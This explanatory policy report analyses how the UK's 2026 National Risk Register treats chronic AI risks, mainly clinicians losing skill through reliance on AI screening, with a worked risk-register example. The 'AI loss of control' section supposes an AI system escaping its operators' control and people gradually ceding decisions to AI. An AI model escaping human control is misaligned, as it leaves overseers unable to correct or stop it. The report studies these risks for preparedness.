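The UK government published a new National Risk Register on 14 July 2026. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026), it contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. At each update, the owner of each risk must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, appear in acute events and make them worse.

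This rule could have kept the screening service's outage entry up to date, because the managers would have had to consider whether clinicians had become worse at working without the AI.

A new entry called "digital resilience failure" would be a good place to apply the rule. The UK Government based it on the global IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. It puts the likelihood at 5–25% over five years and the impact at the second-highest of five levels. The screening service's outage would fall into the same likelihood band, since a 5% chance each year amounts to about 23% over five years. If hospitals, banks and shops gradually lost the ability to work without their computers, the same outage would do more damage from one edition of the register to the next.

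The guide's own example of AI's influence instead describes how AI lets attackers launch cyberattacks faster and with less expertise, which mainly affects the likelihood of an attack. An owner who followed this example could satisfy the rule without asking whether the victims had become less able to cope.

The rule also applies only to chronic risks that worsen an emergency. If doctors find fewer growths during colonoscopies, patients may be harmed even without an emergency. The rule would not require any register entry to include that harm, and the Chronic Risks Analysis does not measure it.

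### AI loss of control

Loss of control over AI shows why it is hard to sort whole subjects into acute and chronic. An AI system might escape its operators' control within hours, which would be an emergency. People might also hand over so many decisions that they gradually became unable to take them back, which would be closer to gradual disempowerment.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the government treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's AI risk register already included such scenarios. He did not say whether the national register would include them too. The July guide does not list loss of control among the new entries.

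By October the government was preparing for it as an emergency. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced work on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents and how to report near misses, and promised to consider loss of control when strengthening a cyber security bill. On the same day, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government would set up a specialist capability for major incidents of this kind.

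These measures are worthwhile, but they are designed for incidents. A near-miss report requires something that almost went wrong at a particular time, so an official who approved every recommendation from an AI system without reading it would not have to file one.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, had raised the problem in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*. CLTR objected that AI was missing from the acute risks even though the government recognised that AI could cause both acute and chronic risks. It also wanted the government to assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years, consider how risks combine, and assign each cross-cutting risk to a particular department or team. The 2026 rule partly meets the request to consider how risks combine, but the AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis has no owner.

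In *Calling for changes to the national risk register*, Berry (2026) announced a letter from four MPs who wanted the register to include risks from the UK's lack of "digital sovereignty", or control over the digital systems it relies on. The register's entry on digital failure, published three months later, covers an outage, but a country could become steadily more dependent on foreign suppliers without having one.

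### A combined entry for the screening service

The screening service could avoid the UK's division by recording the slow loss of skill and the related emergency in one entry. The table below shows such an entry at the end of the first quarter, using the earlier model of unaided skill and its invented rates. The service uses AI in every session and has set a skill floor of 85, below which it considers its clinicians unable to cope safely with an outage.

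| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Clinicians use AI in every session and are losing the ability to read scans without it |
| Level | 98, compared with 100 before the AI arrived |
| Net flow | −2 points a quarter |
| Floor | 85 |
| Time to the floor | 7 quarters |
| Rebuilding time | More than 10 quarters to return from 85 to 95 |
| Related event | Serious AI outage: expected loss of £10,000 a year now and £75,000 at the floor |
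| Owner | Medical director |
| Agreed response | In 55% of sessions, clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's |
| Response at the floor | They do this in every session until the index returns to 95 |

The response lets every patient benefit from the AI while clinicians keep practising. It assumes that reading a scan before seeing the AI's answer maintains a clinician's skill as well as working without AI does. If that assumption is correct, the index would settle at about 86, just above the floor. The service could check the assumption with its regular tests and an occasional period with the AI switched off.

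The entry needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. On the day the service adopts AI, the index is 100 and the time to the floor is:

100 × 0.98ⁿ = 85, so n ≈ 8.0 quarters

Rebuilding takes more than ten quarters, so the service can lose its safety margin faster than it can restore it. If the alarm is set to sound whenever the time left before the margin reaches the floor is shorter than the rebuilding time, it will sound immediately, before any test has shown a decline.

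| Share of sessions with AI and no first reading | Quarters until skill reaches 85 | When the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | Immediately |
| 80% | 11 | After 1 quarter |
| 50% | 37 | After 27 quarters |
| 45% | Never | Never |

An alarm on the first day is useful if a new rota takes a year to prepare, even though skill would decline more slowly as soon as clinicians got more practice. The managers do not have to restore the old rota that day. But if they decide on a change immediately, it takes effect when the index is 92, whereas waiting a year to decide would delay it until the index is 85, with no margin left.

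If they wait until the index reaches 85 to decide, it will have fallen to about 78 by the time the response begins. With a first reading in 55% of sessions, the index would then take almost eight years to return to 85. With a first reading in every session, it would return to 85 within a year but take about three and a half years to get back to 95.

The rates may be wrong, and the true rate of loss could be zero, which would be consistent with the Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies. In that case, the service would have prepared a response it did not need. It could reduce this unnecessary work by preparing the new rota straight away and reviewing the decision after the first annual test.

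### Comparing the five methods

The combined entry draws on several of the methods described so far, which are used for different questions and fail in different ways.

| Method | What it detects | What it needs | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event register | Possible events that an organisation can describe in advance | A scenario, a likelihood, an impact and an owner | Overlooks declines that have no date, and lets impact estimates go out of date |
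| Key risk indicators | A measurement that is approaching a limit | Regular readings, a fixed baseline and a limit that managers cannot easily move | Miss anything the chosen measurement leaves out |
| Stock and flow tracking | How much remains, how fast it is changing and where it may settle | A baseline, and estimates of the rates of loss and rebuilding | Gives misleading forecasts if those rates are wrong |
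| Financial monitoring | Risks that build up across many organisations | Compulsory reporting, comparable data and an authority with power over the whole sector | Can miss dangers from outside the sector, and a moving trend hides steady decline |
| Ecological warning signals | Slower recovery, which may precede an abrupt shift | Frequent measurements over a long period | Produce many false alarms, and give no warning of a smooth decline |

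For a single organisation, the first three methods work best together. The outage still belongs in the register, because the hospital needs a plan for the day it happens. Stock and flow tracking shows how the damage from an outage is growing, and the floor turns the skill index into a key risk indicator. The hospital could do all of this by adding four columns to its existing register.

The kind of monitoring used in finance is needed when the harm falls on other organisations, or when hospitals rely on one another as backups and only a health ministry can see that they have all lost the same skill. Publishing the figures would also put pressure on the ministry to explain any inaction, as bank authorities must.

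The case for ecological warning signals is the weakest, because most organisations will never collect enough data to use them. The fixed reference points and cumulative assessments that ecologists use to track slow loss are much more practical.

### Costs and false alarms

For the screening service, the main burden would probably be on clinicians' time. If a first reading takes as long as working without AI, the agreed response gives up about 55% of the time the AI was saving. A hospital that bought the system because it was short of clinicians may not have the staff for that. It could choose a lower floor instead, and the entry would at least record the choice.

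Testing takes less effort. Suppose, as before, that clinicians originally found 80% of the abnormalities in the test. To have an even chance of detecting the first year's fall from 100 to 92, the service would need about 350 readings of abnormal scans in each of two tests, one at baseline and one a year later. It would have to mix in normal scans, because clinicians who knew that every scan was abnormal would look harder. If half the scans were normal and each reading took two minutes, each test would take about 23 hours of clinicians' time.

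The first annual test has only an even chance of detecting the decline. A second test of the same size a year later would have about a 95% chance, but by then the index would have fallen to the floor. To have a 95% chance after one year, the service would need about 1,200 abnormal readings in each test. It therefore has to pay for larger tests or begin its response before it has convincing evidence.

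More sensitive tests also produce more false alarms. If 100 hospitals each ran the annual test and none had lost any skill, two or three would still appear by chance to have declined significantly at the 95% confidence level. A hospital could repeat the test before changing its rota, which would eliminate most of these false alarms but cause a short delay.

Some false alarms are worth tolerating when a skill takes a long time to rebuild. A needless response means a few months of extra readings for the screening service, while a missed decline could leave it below the floor for years. Tolerating false alarms makes less sense for skills that people can relearn in a week, because monitoring every such skill would be expensive and managers would soon start ignoring the warnings.

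A country would face the same choice on a larger scale. The UK could not track every skill in every profession, and most are not worth tracking. It could start with work that has to continue during an emergency and takes years to learn, such as reading scans or restarting a power grid. For other professions, occasional surveys of how many people employers train might be enough.

### Who should own a gradual risk

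An owner needs the authority to change whatever is causing the decline, so the combined entry names the medical director. Someone outside the service should run the test, because otherwise the medical director would be assessing their own work.

The UK already assigns owners to acute risks. Smyth (2025) told Parliament, in *Department of Health and Social Care*, that each entry in the national register has a designated owner in a government department. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, a progress report by the Cabinet Office (2026), explains that the lead department is normally the one with day-to-day responsibility for the subject. This gives the job to people with the relevant expertise, but slow harms often cross departmental boundaries. If hospitals stopped training clinicians to work without AI, the health department would be responsible for the hospitals, the education department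 for universities and another department for AI policy. Each could reasonably think the problem belonged to another department.

After the COVID-19 pandemic, a House of Lords committee proposed a government chief risk officer to lead a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience. MPs later supported the idea. In a report quoted in Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*, they complained that nobody in government was responsible for forming an overall view of system-wide risks or pressing badly prepared departments to improve.

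Senior officials doubted proposals for a government chief risk officer. Alex Chisholm, then the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, said he wanted "risk to be held by the people who are working in departments", according to Civil Service World's *Perm secs push back at proposals for government chief risk officer*. He was concerned that departments might worry less about their risks if a central officer seemed to be looking after them. Another senior official questioned whether one person could do the job.

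Chisholm's objection is strong if the central officer would own the risks, but weaker if the officer only checks that each risk has an owner, a floor and a recent measurement. Bank supervision already separates these roles, since banks manage their own loans while an authority monitors the total.

In 2025 the Cabinet Office formed the COBR Directorate, which combines its crisis response unit with the team responsible for long-term resilience. The directorate leads the overall resilience system, so it could collect and publish the figures on chronic risks. But emergencies could take up its time. The Cabinet Office says that in the year to July 2026 the directorate supported responses to a drought, three storms, two terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak and a war in the Middle East. A falling skill index would rarely seem as urgent. A small team with no emergency duties would be more likely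 to keep measuring it.

The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce is another candidate. The government launched it in July 2026 under Lord Vallance to put AI "at the very centre of government", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). It also leads wider work on resilience to AI. This remit gives it influence over every department, but it would have a conflict of interest if it had to both encourage officials to use AI and decide when they were using too much.

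It is probably best to divide the work between lead departments and a central team. Each stock, such as the supply of clinicians who can work without AI, would have a lead department responsible for it, which would agree in advance how to respond if the stock fell below its floor. The central team would choose common measurements, publish the results and ask for an explanation whenever a department failed to act. Professional regulators could provide some of the data, because they already have contact with everyone in their profession.

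Someone outside government departments should assess human influence over government, because ministers and officials may be the ones giving it up. A department might hand decisions to AI to save money and then have to judge whether it had gone too far. Parliament is better suited to the task, since it has its own reasons to want officials who can explain and reverse decisions. It could ask the National Audit Office, which examines public spending on its behalf, to plant errors in automated decisions and count how many of them officials catch. Parliament would still have to set the lowest acceptable share of errors caught, and it would need enough members and staff who could question the results without relying on AI.
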